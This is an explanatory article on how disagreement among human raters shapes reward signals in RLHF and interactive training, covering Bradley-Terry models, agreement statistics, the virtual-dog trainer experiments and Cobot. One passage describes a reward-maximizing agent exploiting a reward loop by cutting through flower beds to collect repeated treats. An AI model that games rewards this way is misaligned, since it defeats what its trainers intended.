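# When human raters disagree about how hard to punish errors in AI training

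## How ratings become rewards, and how raters differ over errors

AI developers often can't define a good answer in code, so they ask people to judge what the system does. A person might read a chatbot's reply or watch a simulated animal act. A learning algorithm then adjusts the system to produce more of what people liked. For language models, this method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. OpenAI used it for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

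Raters supply these judgments (they are called trainers when they give feedback live while the system acts). A project may employ dozens or thousands of them, and they judge mistakes by different standards. If an answer about a medicine is clear and thorough but gets one date wrong, one rater might fail it, another might take off a point, and a third might notice the error but say nothing. The algorithm requires a single signal, so developers have to combine these judgments, and they often do so without noticing, by choosing a formula. How much damage this does depends on the form of the judgments and on what the raters disagree about.

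### From a judgment to a training signal

The simplest form of judgment is an absolute rating, a score for one output on its own, such as 7 out of 10. Developers can collect many of these scores and use them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts the score a new output would get. Training typically reduces the squared difference between the predicted score and the rater's score. If several raters scored the same output, the prediction with the smallest total squared difference is the average of their scores, so training pushes the reward model toward that average whether or not anyone chose to average the raters.

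Language-model developers more often ask for a pairwise comparison, in which a rater sees two answers to one question and picks the better one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions rankings, scores and written critiques as alternatives, and attributes the popularity of pairs partly to their simplicity. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that comparing answers is also easier for the rater than writing an ideal one. In their running example, somebody asked two models who the president of South Africa was. One named Jacob Zuma, who had left office. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the rater preferred GPT-4's answer. Training on pairs uses only that choice, not how serious the rater thought the error was.

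Turning choices into numbers takes a model of how people choose. The standard one, the Bradley-Terry model, dates from 1952. It assigns every answer a hidden number r, the answer's reward, and gives the chance that a rater prefers A to B as

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If answers A and B have equal rewards, the chance that a rater prefers A is 50%. The chance rises to 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, 88% if it is higher by 2, and 98% if it is higher by 4. The reward model assigns a number to each answer, and the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. This penalty is 0.31 if the model scored the preferred answer higher by 1, and 1.31 if it scored that answer lower by 1.

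*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Because only the differences matter, adding 100 to every reward leaves every probability unchanged. A reward of 3.2 for a single answer therefore has no meaning by itself, and developers have to test a reward model on how well it predicts comparisons outside its training data.

In the last step, a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the chatbot to give answers with high predicted reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Liu and colleagues give the ideal solution in closed form. It implies that the odds of producing answer A rather than answer B equal the odds in the starting model multiplied by exp((rA − rB)/τ), where rA and rB are the answers' rewards and τ sets the strength of the penalty. As before, only the difference between the rewards counts, but now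 its size matters too. With τ at 1, a lead of 1 multiplies the odds by 2.7 and a lead of 2 by 7.4. Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons. This method, called direct preference optimization, relies on the same Bradley-Terry assumption.

Live feedback is older than either of these. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an introductory book that shares its title with the statisticians' survey, traces the word "reward" to experiments on animal learning and to the Law of Effect, the principle that an animal repeats actions that bring it satisfaction. A trainer watches the system act and responds with +1 for good, −1 for bad, or nothing. In the simplest algorithm the system keeps an estimate of how good each action is in each situation and moves it a little way towards the latest feedback:

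new estimate = old estimate + α × (feedback − old estimate)

If α is 0.1 and the estimate starts at zero, one reward raises it to 0.1 and a second raises it to 0.19. This kind of feedback works like an absolute rating because it applies to a single action, without comparing it to another. Lambert also notes a mismatch between the mathematics, which uses a fixed number for a given action in a given situation, and people's preferences, which drift even over one long labelling session.

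### What raters can differ about

Two raters may give an answer different scores for quite separate reasons. A small formula, much cruder than any real person, separates the main ones for written answers:

score = c + b × (helpfulness − w × number of errors)

The constant c reflects a rater's severity, the tendency to score everything lower than other raters do. The lower the c, the more severe the rater. It doesn't measure how much a rater cares about errors in particular.

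The multiplier b represents scale use. Some raters use only the middle of a ten-point scale, while others use the full range. This difference matters most when developers average scores. A rater who prefers one answer by 6 points will outweigh four raters who prefer the other by 1 point each, perhaps only because those four dislike extreme numbers. Scale use also affects the chatbot through the exponential rule above. If one answer's lead over another shrinks from 1 to 0.5, training multiplies the odds in its favor by 1.65 instead of 2.7.

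Raters also differ in error weight, w, which is how much a rater counts a mistake against an output's other merits. People usually mean this when they call a rater strict about errors, though in a table of scores it can look just like severity. A low error weight can also look like carelessness. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a labeler may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong. A rater who missed the false statement and a rater who saw it and did not mind will both deduct nothing.

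Feedback strategy is a trainer's habit of rewarding, punishing or staying silent after right and wrong actions. It applies to live training and does not fit into the formula. Suppose one trainer rewards right actions and stays silent after wrong ones, while a second punishes wrong actions and stays silent after right ones. An algorithm that treats silence as zero will learn values near +1 for right actions and 0 for wrong ones from the first trainer, and near 0 and −1 from the second. Either trainer alone teaches the same gap of 1 between right and wrong. But if the second trainer supervises the right action and the first supervises the wrong one, the algorithm receives only silence and learns a value of zero for both.

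### One pair of answers, three raters

Answer A has a helpfulness of 8 and one error, while Answer B has a helpfulness of 6 and no errors. Nora deducts 1 point per error. Paul does the same but also takes 2 points off every answer he reads. Rita deducts 4 points per error but, like Nora, makes no other deductions.

| Rater | Score for A | Score for B | Lead of A | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora (1 per error) | 7 | 6 | +1 | A |
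| Paul (1 per error, 2 off everything) | 5 | 4 | +1 | A |
| Rita (4 per error) | 4 | 6 | −2 | B |

Paul's extra 2 points apply to both answers, so his severity cancels out in a pairwise comparison. If the raters' scores were used as rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula, Nora and Paul would each have a 73% chance of choosing A. Rita's heavier deduction applies only to A, so it doesn't cancel, and her chance of choosing A would be 12%. The two answers tie when a rater deducts 2 points per error. Raters who deduct less prefer A, and those who deduct more prefer B.

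Absolute ratings have the opposite problem with Paul. If Nora and Paul both score both answers, the averages are 6 for A and 5 for B, which preserves their order. But budgets often allow only one rater per answer. If Paul scores only A and gives it a 5, and Nora scores only B and gives it a 6, a reward model trained on those scores learns that B is better, even though both raters prefer A. Over thousands of randomly assigned answers, Paul's offset becomes noise, so more data is needed, but the noise doesn't systematically favor any group of answers. If he happens to rate most of the answers on one subject, or most of one system's output, his offset becomes a bias against them. Statisticians can correct for this with methods such as the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates each rater's severity together with the quality of each answer.

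Comparisons remove raters' severity from the data even where it carried information, so developers shouldn't always ask for them. A rater comparing two dangerous answers ranks the less dangerous one higher, and the comparison doesn't record the rater's view that nobody should see either.

Comparisons also don't resolve Rita's disagreement with the other raters. The usual Bradley-Terry formula assumes, as Liu and colleagues put it, that all annotators share the same hidden preferences. If Nora, Paul and Rita each cast one vote, the best-fitting lead for A is 0.69, which the formula converts to a two-in-three chance that A is preferred. If the votes are evenly split, the best-fitting lead is zero, though *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that actual reward models score split-vote pairs much like pairs on which raters agree.

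A common refinement gives each rater a reliability β and multiplies the reward difference by it, so that a careful rater's choices follow the shared rewards closely and a careless rater's choices are closer to random. This does not describe Rita either. If A's shared reward is higher, any positive β still makes A her more likely choice, so the positive β that best fits her steady preference for B is close to zero, which treats her as unreliable. A negative β would reverse her predicted choice on every pair, including pairs of answers without errors, where she agrees with Nora completely. Liu and colleagues discuss richer models that give individual raters or groups their own rewards, but they argue that the harder problem is first deciding whether to estimate an average, the view of a subgroup, each person's own view, or some compromise.

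### Measuring how far raters agree

Before pooling ratings, researchers usually check how well their raters agree. The obvious measure, the share of items to which two raters give the same label, overstates agreement when one label is rare. Artstein gives the example of two annotators who search a text of 19,000 words and symbols for the roughly 200 that report the renaming of a gene. If each marks 200 and none of their choices overlap, they still agree on 98% of the text.

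Agreement coefficients correct for this. Cohen's kappa, for two raters who sort the same items into categories, is

κ = (po − pe) / (1 − pe)

where po is the observed share of agreement and pe is the share that chance would produce, given how often each rater uses each category. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and anything worse than chance is negative. The gene annotators score about −0.01.

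In a hypothetical example, two raters review 100 chatbot answers and flag the ones with unacceptable errors. The strict rater flags 40. The lenient rater flags 20, all of which the strict rater also flags. They agree on 20 flags and 60 passes, so raw agreement is 80%. By chance, they would both flag an answer with probability 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 and both pass it with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so expected chance agreement is 56%. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or about 0.55.

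A kappa of 0.55 is middling, even though both raters' flags fit the same ranking of the answers from worst to best. The lenient rater flags the worst 20 and the strict rater flags the worst 40. Two raters with these flag rates cannot reach a kappa higher than 0.55. Statisticians call this ceiling maxKappa, and *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting it next to kappa.

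Their paper also shows how much kappa depends on how common each label is. Two examiners judged whether the left eyes of 60 dogs were grounds for not breeding the animals. They agreed on 53 eyes, or 88%, but 52 of those agreements were "yes" and only one was "no", and kappa was 0.18. When the researchers redistributed the same 53 agreements into 27 "yes" and 26 "no", kappa rose to 0.77. Likewise, if serious errors are rare in a set of chatbot answers, kappa can be low even when raters seldom disagree.

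Flags are yes or no, but scores fall on a scale. Plain kappa ignores how far apart two scores are, so it treats a 4 against a 5 the same as a 1 against a 5. Quadratic weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of the gap between the scores, so a gap of 4 points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of 1. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed weighted disagreement to the weighted disagreement expected by chance.

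If a lenient rater gives the scores 2, 3, 4 and 5 equally often and a severe rater always scores exactly 1 point lower, they never give the same score. Their plain kappa is −0.23, their quadratic weighted kappa is 0.71, and the ordinary correlation between their scores is 1. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, warns against taking correlation for agreement because raters' scores can correlate perfectly and still differ by a constant amount.

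Krippendorff's alpha copes with messier data. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

α = 1 − Do / De

with Do the observed disagreement and De the disagreement to expect by chance. It takes any number of raters and tolerates gaps, which suits projects where each person sees only part of the material. The analyst chooses how to measure the distance between two values. In one of Krippendorff's examples four observers assign values from 1 to 5 to twelve items and leave seven cells empty. Alpha is 0.74 if the values are mere names, so that any mismatch counts in full, and 0.85 if they are points on a numerical scale, because most of the mismatches are near misses.

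None of these coefficients can distinguish a difference in threshold from confusion. We can compare the strict and lenient raters with another pair who each flag 30 answers but share only 20 of those flags. In this crossed pair, each rater flags ten answers that the other passes.

| 100 answers | Strict and lenient pair | Crossed pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 20 | 20 |
| Only one flags | 20, all by the strict rater | 20, ten by each |
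| Neither flags | 60 | 60 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| maxKappa | 0.55 | 1.00 |

Alpha is identical for the two pairs because it counts which labels meet on the same answer and ignores who gave them. (James states that alpha and Cohen's kappa coincide for two raters, unordered categories and no gaps. They do not quite, as the strict and lenient pair shows: kappa works out chance from each rater's own flag rate, alpha from the pooled one.)

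Specialists already recognize that raters can disagree in different ways. *Systematic and Random Disagreement and the Reliability of Nominal Data* opens with the complaint that most reliability measures do not distinguish between kinds of disagreement. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), on AI in education, lists noise, an ambiguous concept and real differences between raters as possible causes of the same low agreement figure. Winsteps' *Inter-rater and intra-rater Reliability*, a manual page for software that fits the many-facet Rasch model, treats whether raters agree and whether they are equally severe as separate questions. The distinction matters for training because more data will dilute random mistakes, but a learning algorithm will learn a steady difference between raters.

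The direction of the disagreements helps show whether one rater is stricter than the other. McNemar's test checks whether each rater flags about the same number of answers that the other doesn't. The crossed pair split evenly, ten and ten. The strict and lenient pair split twenty to nothing, which coin tosses would produce about twice in a million tries. However, the test is less sensitive in small samples. In the left eyes of the 60 dogs, six of the seven disagreements went the same way, but the p-value was 0.059, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

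Even a lopsided split doesn't show whether two raters agree about the order of the answers. Suppose Nora and Rita each flag every answer they score below 5. Rita never scores an answer higher than Nora does, so she flags everything Nora flags and some other answers, including answer A. Their flags alone look exactly like those of a lenient and a severe rater who agree about the order. But when asked to choose between A and B, they pick different answers.

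## Trainers who punish and trainers who stay silent: the virtual dog experiments

If a trainer usually rewards good moves, her silence suggests that the last move was bad, but if she only steps in to punish, it suggests that the move was fine.

To find out which habits people have, computer scientists asked volunteers and paid online workers to train a cartoon dog. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) gives the fullest account. The dog stood in the middle of a field. Every two seconds a rat appeared at one of 12 points around the screen, three on each side, and the dog ran towards one of the four sides. If it picked the rat's side, it chased the rat off. The trainer could respond with a reward, a punishment or nothing, and pressed a separate button once she considered the dog trained.

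Nobody could reasonably dispute which moves were mistakes, because each of the 12 positions had one right move and the dog's choice didn't affect where the next rat came from. Reward and punishment each had only one strength. Since trainers couldn't differ in severity, scale use or error weight, they differed mainly in feedback strategy.

### How often people stayed silent

Loftin and colleagues recruited volunteers from a university game design class, a computer science mailing list and two online dog-training communities, one of them a Facebook group about positive reinforcement. Across two studies, 105 people completed 227 training sessions, each with a new virtual dog that had to learn from scratch. For each session, the researchers calculated how often the trainer responded to right moves and how often to wrong ones. They then sorted the sessions into four strategies according to whether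 each rate was above or below one half.

They then repeated the task on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Workers earned 25 cents, plus a bonus if the agent learned at least 90% of the right moves. The last column below adds up the first three Mechanical Turk tasks, excluding sessions in which the agent learned less than half of the moves.

| Feedback strategy | After most right moves | After most wrong moves | Volunteer sessions | Mechanical Turk sessions |
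|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Reward | Punishment | 93 (41%) | 446 (86%) |
| Reward-focused | Reward | Silence | 125 (55%) | 59 (11%) |
| Punishment-focused | Silence | Punishment | 6 (3%) | 4 (1%) |
| Inactive | Silence | Silence | 3 (1%) | 10 (2%) |

One group of people usually stayed silent when the dog made a mistake, while the other usually punished it. Recruitment probably explains much of this difference. Many dog trainers learn to reward good behavior and avoid punishment, and in the first volunteer study, people with more dog-training experience were more likely to use a reward-focused strategy. In the second study, only four participants had never trained a dog, and 62 of 83 sessions began as reward-focused, compared with 64 of 144 in the first. The bonus seems a weaker explanation, because the share of balanced sessions barely changed, from 85% to 88%, when the researchers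 tripled it to 75 cents.

The agent's appearance made little difference to how people trained it. Some workers trained a robot that chased batteries, a snake that chased birds or a plain arrow that chased squares. Trainers were reward-focused in 14% of the sessions with the dog and 10% of those with the robot, and strategies did not differ significantly between the two. Among people who had never trained a dog, however, reward-focused training appeared more common with the virtual dog than with the robot, perhaps because they felt sorry for the dog.

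In two further tasks, the dog cried out when the trainer punished it. Trainers were reward-focused in 17 of these 71 sessions (24%), against 14% and 10% in the comparable tasks without the cry. The differences were again not statistically significant, and the researchers couldn't check whether the workers had their speakers on. Showing trainers the dog's current accuracy lowered the reward-focused share in one task and raised it in another. Loftin and colleagues conclude that both the cry and the accuracy display made reward-focused training more likely, but these results are too weak to support that conclusion.

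Some trainers also changed their approach partway through. In the first volunteer study, ten sessions went from reward-focused to balanced. The 2015 paper gives this as 6.9% of all 144 sessions. In the earlier *Learning Something from Nothing*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues gave it as 15.6% of the 64 sessions that began as reward-focused. One participant described leaving mistakes unpunished while the dog was new and punishing them once it should have known better.

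### What a silence is worth

Loftin and colleagues describe a trainer with three numbers. The first, μ+, is the probability that she stays silent after a move she considers right. The second, μ−, is the probability that she stays silent after a move she considers wrong. The third, ε, is the probability that she misjudges the move in the first place. The chances of silence are then

P(silence after a right move) = (1 − ε)μ+ + εμ−

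P(silence after a wrong move) = εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ−

Suppose a reward-focused trainer has μ+ = 0.1, μ− = 0.9 and ε = 0.05. After a right move, the probability of silence is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.14. After a wrong move, it is 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.86. For a punishment-focused trainer, with μ+ = 0.9 and μ− = 0.1, the two probabilities swap.

| Trainer and move | Reward | Punishment | Silence |
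|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused, right move | 0.855 | 0.005 | 0.14 |
| Reward-focused, wrong move | 0.045 | 0.095 | 0.86 |
| Punishment-focused, right move | 0.095 | 0.045 | 0.86 |
| Punishment-focused, wrong move | 0.005 | 0.855 | 0.14 |

For every trainer, a reward is 19 times as likely after a right move as after a wrong one, and a punishment is 19 times as likely after a wrong move as after a right one. With an unbalanced trainer, silence is about six times as likely after one kind of move as after the other, and which kind depends on the trainer. With a balanced trainer, whose μ values are both 0.1, silence is equally likely after right and wrong moves, so it carries no information.

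The 5% error rate is realistic. Loftin and colleagues estimated 8.5% for the volunteers and 3.4% for the workers who trained the dog and the robot. They could only count errors in explicit feedback, because there is no button press to check when a trainer stays silent. Some volunteers reported pressing the wrong button or pressing it too late.

### Two algorithms that use the trainer's habits

The group built two learning algorithms on this model and introduced them in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014). The simpler one, SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning), needs the trainer's μ values in advance. It works as follows:

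1. For each of the 12 positions, give each of the four possible moves a probability of 0.25 of being the one the trainer wants.
2. When a rat appears, make the most probable move for that position.
3. Wait for the trainer's response. If she presses more than one button, keep only the last press.
4. Multiply each move's probability by the chance of that response if that move were the right one. Then rescale the four probabilities so that they add up to 1.

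Suppose the dog runs left on its first try and the trainer stays silent. With the reward-focused values above, SABL multiplies the probability of "left" by 0.14 and each of the other three by 0.86. After rescaling, "left" falls from 25% to about 5%, and the dog will try something else next time. With the punishment-focused values, "left" rises to 67% and the dog will run left again. With a balanced strategy, the trainer's silence leaves all four probabilities unchanged.

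In practice, the algorithm isn't given a trainer's μ values, so I-SABL (the I stands for "inferring") estimates them during training. Once explicit rewards have established the right move for a few positions, I-SABL can use the trainer's reactions to wrong moves there to interpret her silences elsewhere.

The procedure, called expectation maximization, alternates between two calculations. It starts with a random guess at the policy, the full list of right moves. Given that guess, it weighs every combination of μ+ and μ− between 0 and 1 by how well it explains the whole history of moves and responses. Then, for each position, it picks the move with the highest value of

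α × (rewards − punishments) + β × silences

where the counts cover only the responses to that move at that position. The new policy becomes the next guess, and the algorithm repeats both calculations until the policy stops changing. It does all this again after every episode.

The weight β depends on the trainer's habits. If the algorithm were certain of the reward-focused values, α would be ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 and β would be ln(0.14/0.86) = −1.82, so a silence would count against a move about 60% as much as a punishment. β would be +1.82 for a punishment-focused trainer and zero for a balanced one.

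### Results with volunteers and simulated trainers

For comparison, Loftin and colleagues wrote two learners that treat feedback as a number, +1 for each reward and −1 for each punishment. Both average these values for every move at every position and choose the move with the highest average. The first, M−0, skips episodes without feedback. It was modeled on TAMER, which Knox and Stone published in 2009. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) explains that a TAMER agent predicts the trainer's feedback by minimizing the squared error on all the feedback given so far, then takes the action with the highest prediction. Developers use the same rule to fit reward models to absolute ratings. The second learner, M+0, records silence as a zero, a rule borrowed from the chat-room agent Cobot.

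The first volunteer study had 126 users, 71 of whom finished training at least one dog. SABL learned all 12 moves in 53% of sessions, M−0 in 17% and M+0 in 19%. In this study SABL assumed a balanced trainer and so learned nothing from silence, which means its lead must come from how it used explicit feedback. SABL kept only the last button press in each episode, which let trainers correct a slip at once, whereas the numeric learners added up all the presses. SABL also treated each response as evidence about which move was right rather than as an amount to average. The study didn't test these two differences separately.

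The second study, with 43 users of whom 26 finished at least one dog, gives better evidence about silence. (The finishers in the two studies add up to 97, not the 105 in the analysis of strategies.) I-SABL learned all the moves in 50% of sessions, while SABL, which again assumed a balanced trainer, did so in 23%. The two took about equally long to learn half or three quarters of the moves, and I-SABL did better only after that, as one would expect if it first needed some explicit feedback to infer the trainer's habits. Loftin and colleagues attribute SABL's drop from 53% in the first study to 23% in the second to the larger share of experienced dog trainers, who left more mistakes unanswered. The second study did not test the numeric learners, so they cannot be compared directly with I-SABL.

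The researchers ran a cleaner test with simulated trainers, using a larger task with 192 possible policies on a 15 by 15 grid. They kept the μ and ε values from the example above and measured the average number of steps each algorithm took to identify the right policy.

| Simulated trainer | I-SABL | SABL, correct strategy | SABL, assuming balanced | SABL, assuming the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
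| Reward-focused | 69 | 65 | 153 | Failed in most runs |
| Punishment-focused | 76 | 51 | 191 | Failed in most runs |

Ignoring silence more than doubled the training time, and misinterpreting it usually prevented learning. With a balanced trainer, the assumption about silence mattered much less because there was so little silence to misread. The conditions were favorable for both algorithms because the simulated trainers followed exactly the model that the algorithms assume. Real people behave in ways the model doesn't describe: they change strategy, press buttons late and sometimes reward an impressive move several times.

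### Do trainers mean their feedback as a message?

SABL assumes that a trainer who gives a reward means "that was right". Standard reinforcement learning treats reward as a quantity for the agent to maximize. Psychologists have tested which assumption fits how people teach.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, showed 39 people a dog in a three-by-three grid of garden tiles. The dog was supposed to follow a path to the house and stay off the flower beds. After each move, the participants chose a response on a scale from −1, a mild shock, to +1, a few treats. The experiment relied on a loophole. If a trainer rewards every step along the path and punishes trespassing only moderately, a dog that wants treats should never go home. It can walk up the path, cut back through the flower beds, take the punishment and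 start again.

Of the 39 participants, 36 left such a loop open. One six-step circuit through the garden earned the dog 1.20 points on average, even though most participants believed that a dog would accept two scoldings to get four praises. An agent that treats each response as a judgment of the last move would easily learn the route from the same feedback. The result didn't depend on the kind of punishment. In a follow-up, 36 of 40 people left a loop open when the responses were physical, ranging from shock to biscuit, and 35 of 40 did so when they were purely verbal.

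People became less generous over time. When they trained a single dog that steadily improved, the circuit was still worth 0.67 points after two days of perfect behavior. In a second group, after seven perfect days, it was worth 0.19 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An algorithm that averages numbers will lower the value of a familiar success when a trainer stops rewarding it, even though her opinion of it hasn't changed.

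In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found that people think similarly about punishing one another. Participants expected a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it got the message across. On this view, the strength of a punishment is a poor guide to how bad the trainer thinks the mistake was.

The garden study also showed a disagreement that the rat task couldn't produce. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier report on the same 39 people, grouped them by their patterns of feedback. Seventeen rewarded right moves and punished wrong ones, and some of them responded more strongly than others, which is a difference in scale use. Another 17 rewarded the dog for being on the path at all, even when it was walking away from the house. When asked beforehand what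 they were teaching, 12 of these 17 mentioned the house, so most of them understood the goal. Only one of the 39 people taught in a way that suited a reward-maximizing dog.

A later experiment by Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, complicates this picture. They recruited 791 people to train dogs on a strip of four tiles with a door at the right-hand end. The trainer had to teach the dog to head for the door from every tile, but the dog started next to the door, so she had to lure it away first and then reverse what she had taught it. Some dogs maximized rewards, giving different weight to future ones, and others treated feedback as a signal about the last move. The researchers proved that an ideal teacher with full knowledge of the dog could teach every type equally fast, in 11 steps on average,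 so differences in how well people taught each type should reveal what they assume about the learner.

Reward-maximizing dogs that gave no weight to future rewards did best, succeeding 47% and 51% of the time. Signal-based dogs succeeded only 26% to 33% of the time, though they should have been the easiest to train if people teach by sending signals. Reward maximizers that gave future rewards a lot of weight did worst, at 22% to 25%, which does agree with Ho and colleagues.

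The two kinds of dog that ignored the future are more alike than their labels suggest. One of the signal-based types averaged all past feedback on a move, while the most successful type gave the latest response 90% of the weight. After one full reward and then one full punishment for the same move, the first dog's estimate is 0 and the second's is −0.81. A dog that forgets quickly has an advantage in a task where trainers must undo their own teaching. So the result doesn't refute the communication account, though it does suggest that people expect a learner to act on what they told it last.

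### Two trainers, one dog

In all these experiments, each agent had a single trainer. Loftin and colleagues didn't test agents with several trainers, so any conclusion about that case is an inference from the model.

Suppose the reward-focused and punishment-focused trainers from the earlier example take turns equally often, and the algorithm has no record of which one is training. The probability of silence is then (0.14 + 0.86)/2 = 0.5 after a right move, and also 0.5 after a wrong one. Each trainer's silence was informative on its own, but the algorithm can learn nothing from the pooled silence, and half of all episodes end that way. I-SABL wouldn't help, because it fits a single pair of μ values. The pooled responses have the same probabilities as those of one trainer who stays silent after half of right moves and half of wrong moves. Both μ values for such a trainer are 0.5, so β is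 zero.

Unequal numbers create a different problem. If the pool had the volunteers' ratio of 125 reward-focused sessions to 6 punishment-focused ones, silence would be almost five times as likely after a wrong move as after a right one. An algorithm that learned this average would do well with most trainers, but it would treat a punishment-focused trainer's silence as a sign that the move was wrong, even when she meant to approve it. In the simulations, SABL failed to learn when it made this mistake with all the feedback. It is unknown how much harm the mistake would do if it affected only a small share.

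The obvious remedy is to record which trainer gave each response and estimate a separate μ value for each trainer. A simpler one is to agree beforehand on what silence means. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Cederborg and others in which the researchers told trainers of a Pac-Man agent whether it would interpret their silence as approval or disapproval. The agent performed well when its interpretation matched the instructions.

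Neither remedy would resolve the garden case, where one trainer punishes a dog for walking back along the path and another rewards it. The two trainers disagree about which moves are wrong, and SABL can only treat a reward for a wrong move as a trainer's mistake.

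## One agent trained by 254 people: Cobot

Unlike the virtual dogs, which each had a single trainer, a program called Cobot had 254, often several in the same room, and they liked different things. Cobot was a character in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world that Pavel Curtis founded at Xerox PARC in 1990. Users walked between rooms, talked, and typed verbs such as "hug" to perform actions. Cobot spent most of its time in the Living Room, a public space that usually held five to twenty people.

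At first, Cobot responded only when users addressed it. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues report in *Cobot* that from May 10, 2000 it also acted unprompted, choosing one of nine actions every few minutes. It could stay silent, comment on the mood of the room, introduce two users, raise a topic in one of four ways, or start a roll call in one of two ways. In a roll call, a popular word game, someone announces a feeling, such as being tired of Monica Lewinsky, and everyone who shares it joins in. Nobody could say whether starting a roll call was right, whereas the dog trainers had a right answer for every rat. Some users loved roll calls and others found them annoying.

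### A separate value function for each user

Any user could type "reward" or "punish", which sent Cobot a positive or negative number. The researchers also counted everyday verbs of approval and disapproval, such as "hug" and "spank", because people were already using them on Cobot. These implicit signals carried smaller numbers. Cobot credited all feedback to its latest unprompted action, so a reward for a good reply went to the wrong action.

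Some people used the verbs more forcefully than others. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006), a longer account of the project, gives totals for two of the most enthusiastic trainers. User M responded to 594 actions with feedback worth 607.63 points, ignoring plus and minus signs, or about 1.02 points per action. User S responded to 69 actions with 105.93 points, or about 1.54 per action. If the feedback were simply added up, an average response from S would count about 50% more than one from M.

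Cobot learned a separate value function for each user rather than simply summing everyone's feedback. Each function estimated how good each action was in each situation, based only on that user's feedback. To choose an action, Cobot mixed the policies of the users who were present. If one user's policy chose a roll call 99% of the time and another's chose all nine actions equally often, an equal mixture would start a roll call about 55% of the time.

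Isbell and colleagues had three reasons for this design. Different people wanted different things, and an algorithm with one shared value function would have had to learn how much each user's identity mattered. Data was also scarce, at fewer than 700 training examples a month, and a single function that tracked which of some 250 people were present would have needed far more. Finally, they expected a few enthusiasts to do most of the training and didn't want those people to control Cobot's behavior when they weren't there.

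By October 10, Cobot had taken 63,123 unprompted actions, and users had given feedback on 3,171 of them (about 5%). Of the 254 users who gave any feedback, 218 did so 20 times or fewer and only 15 did so 50 times or more. User M alone responded to almost a fifth of the actions that received feedback.

Pooling everyone's feedback could have let one active user outweigh the rest. Suppose User M rewards 500 roll calls and ten other users each punish two. If a reward counts as +1 and a punishment as −1, the average for a roll call is (500 − 20)/520, or +0.92. An algorithm that learned this average would keep starting roll calls after M had left, even though the other ten users had punished them. Isbell and colleagues report no comparison with a version that had one shared value function, so their experiment doesn't measure how much the separate functions helped.

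For most users, Cobot learned a policy close to choosing at random, because they gave too little feedback or had no strong preferences. M and S were clear exceptions. For M, Cobot learned to choose roll calls 99% of the time. For S, it learned to choose comments on the mood of the room 38% of the time, compared with 11% under random choice. Cobot's behavior shifted towards either user's preferences when that user arrived and back when they left.

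A few users' preferences depended on the situation. User O disliked roll calls most when there had already been several. User P followed Cobot to its home, a room where it was usually alone, and seemed to want different behavior there than in the Living Room.

### Why the average reward fell

Cobot's average reward fell over time. Researchers usually judge a reinforcement learning agent by this measure, which should rise as the agent learns. Isbell and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that LambdaMOO users valued novelty, so a feature that was exciting in May could be tiresome by October. The second is that once Cobot behaved as a user wished, she no longer felt the need to reward it or to punish its occasional mistakes. Both M and S gave less feedback over the months, even though Cobot had learned their preferences.

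The second effect alone can make the average reward fall as the agent improves. A user might like 60 of Cobot's first 100 actions, reward 20 of those and punish 10 of the others, for an average of +0.10. Later she might like 95 actions out of 100 but reward only three and punish none, which lowers the average by 70%, to +0.03.

Isbell and colleagues also plotted total feedback, counting punishments as positive numbers, and it fell too. So users weren't simply replacing rewards with punishments. But users may give less feedback because they are satisfied or because they are bored, and the totals don't distinguish between the two.

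A better check compared three orderings of the nine actions for a given user: how much reward she had given each one, how likely her learned policy was to choose it, and how much more often Cobot took it when she was present. The orderings agreed almost perfectly for User M and very strongly for User S. This is good evidence that the learning worked, but weaker evidence that the users were still happy, because the comparison relies on past feedback and the agreement would be just as strong if a user had since tired of roll calls.

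### Shelton's case against adding up rewards

Isbell and colleagues cite a paper by one of their team, Shelton (2000), for the details of how Cobot learned and combined its policies. *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning* describes a hypothetical home entertainment system that senses who is in the room and picks a television program. Each resident has a dial for rewarding it. If one resident habitually turns her dial twice as far as everyone else, adding up the rewards gives her twice the influence. Rescaling her rewards wouldn't fully fix this, because people can stretch a scale unevenly, and those who know they are training the system may exaggerate to get their way.

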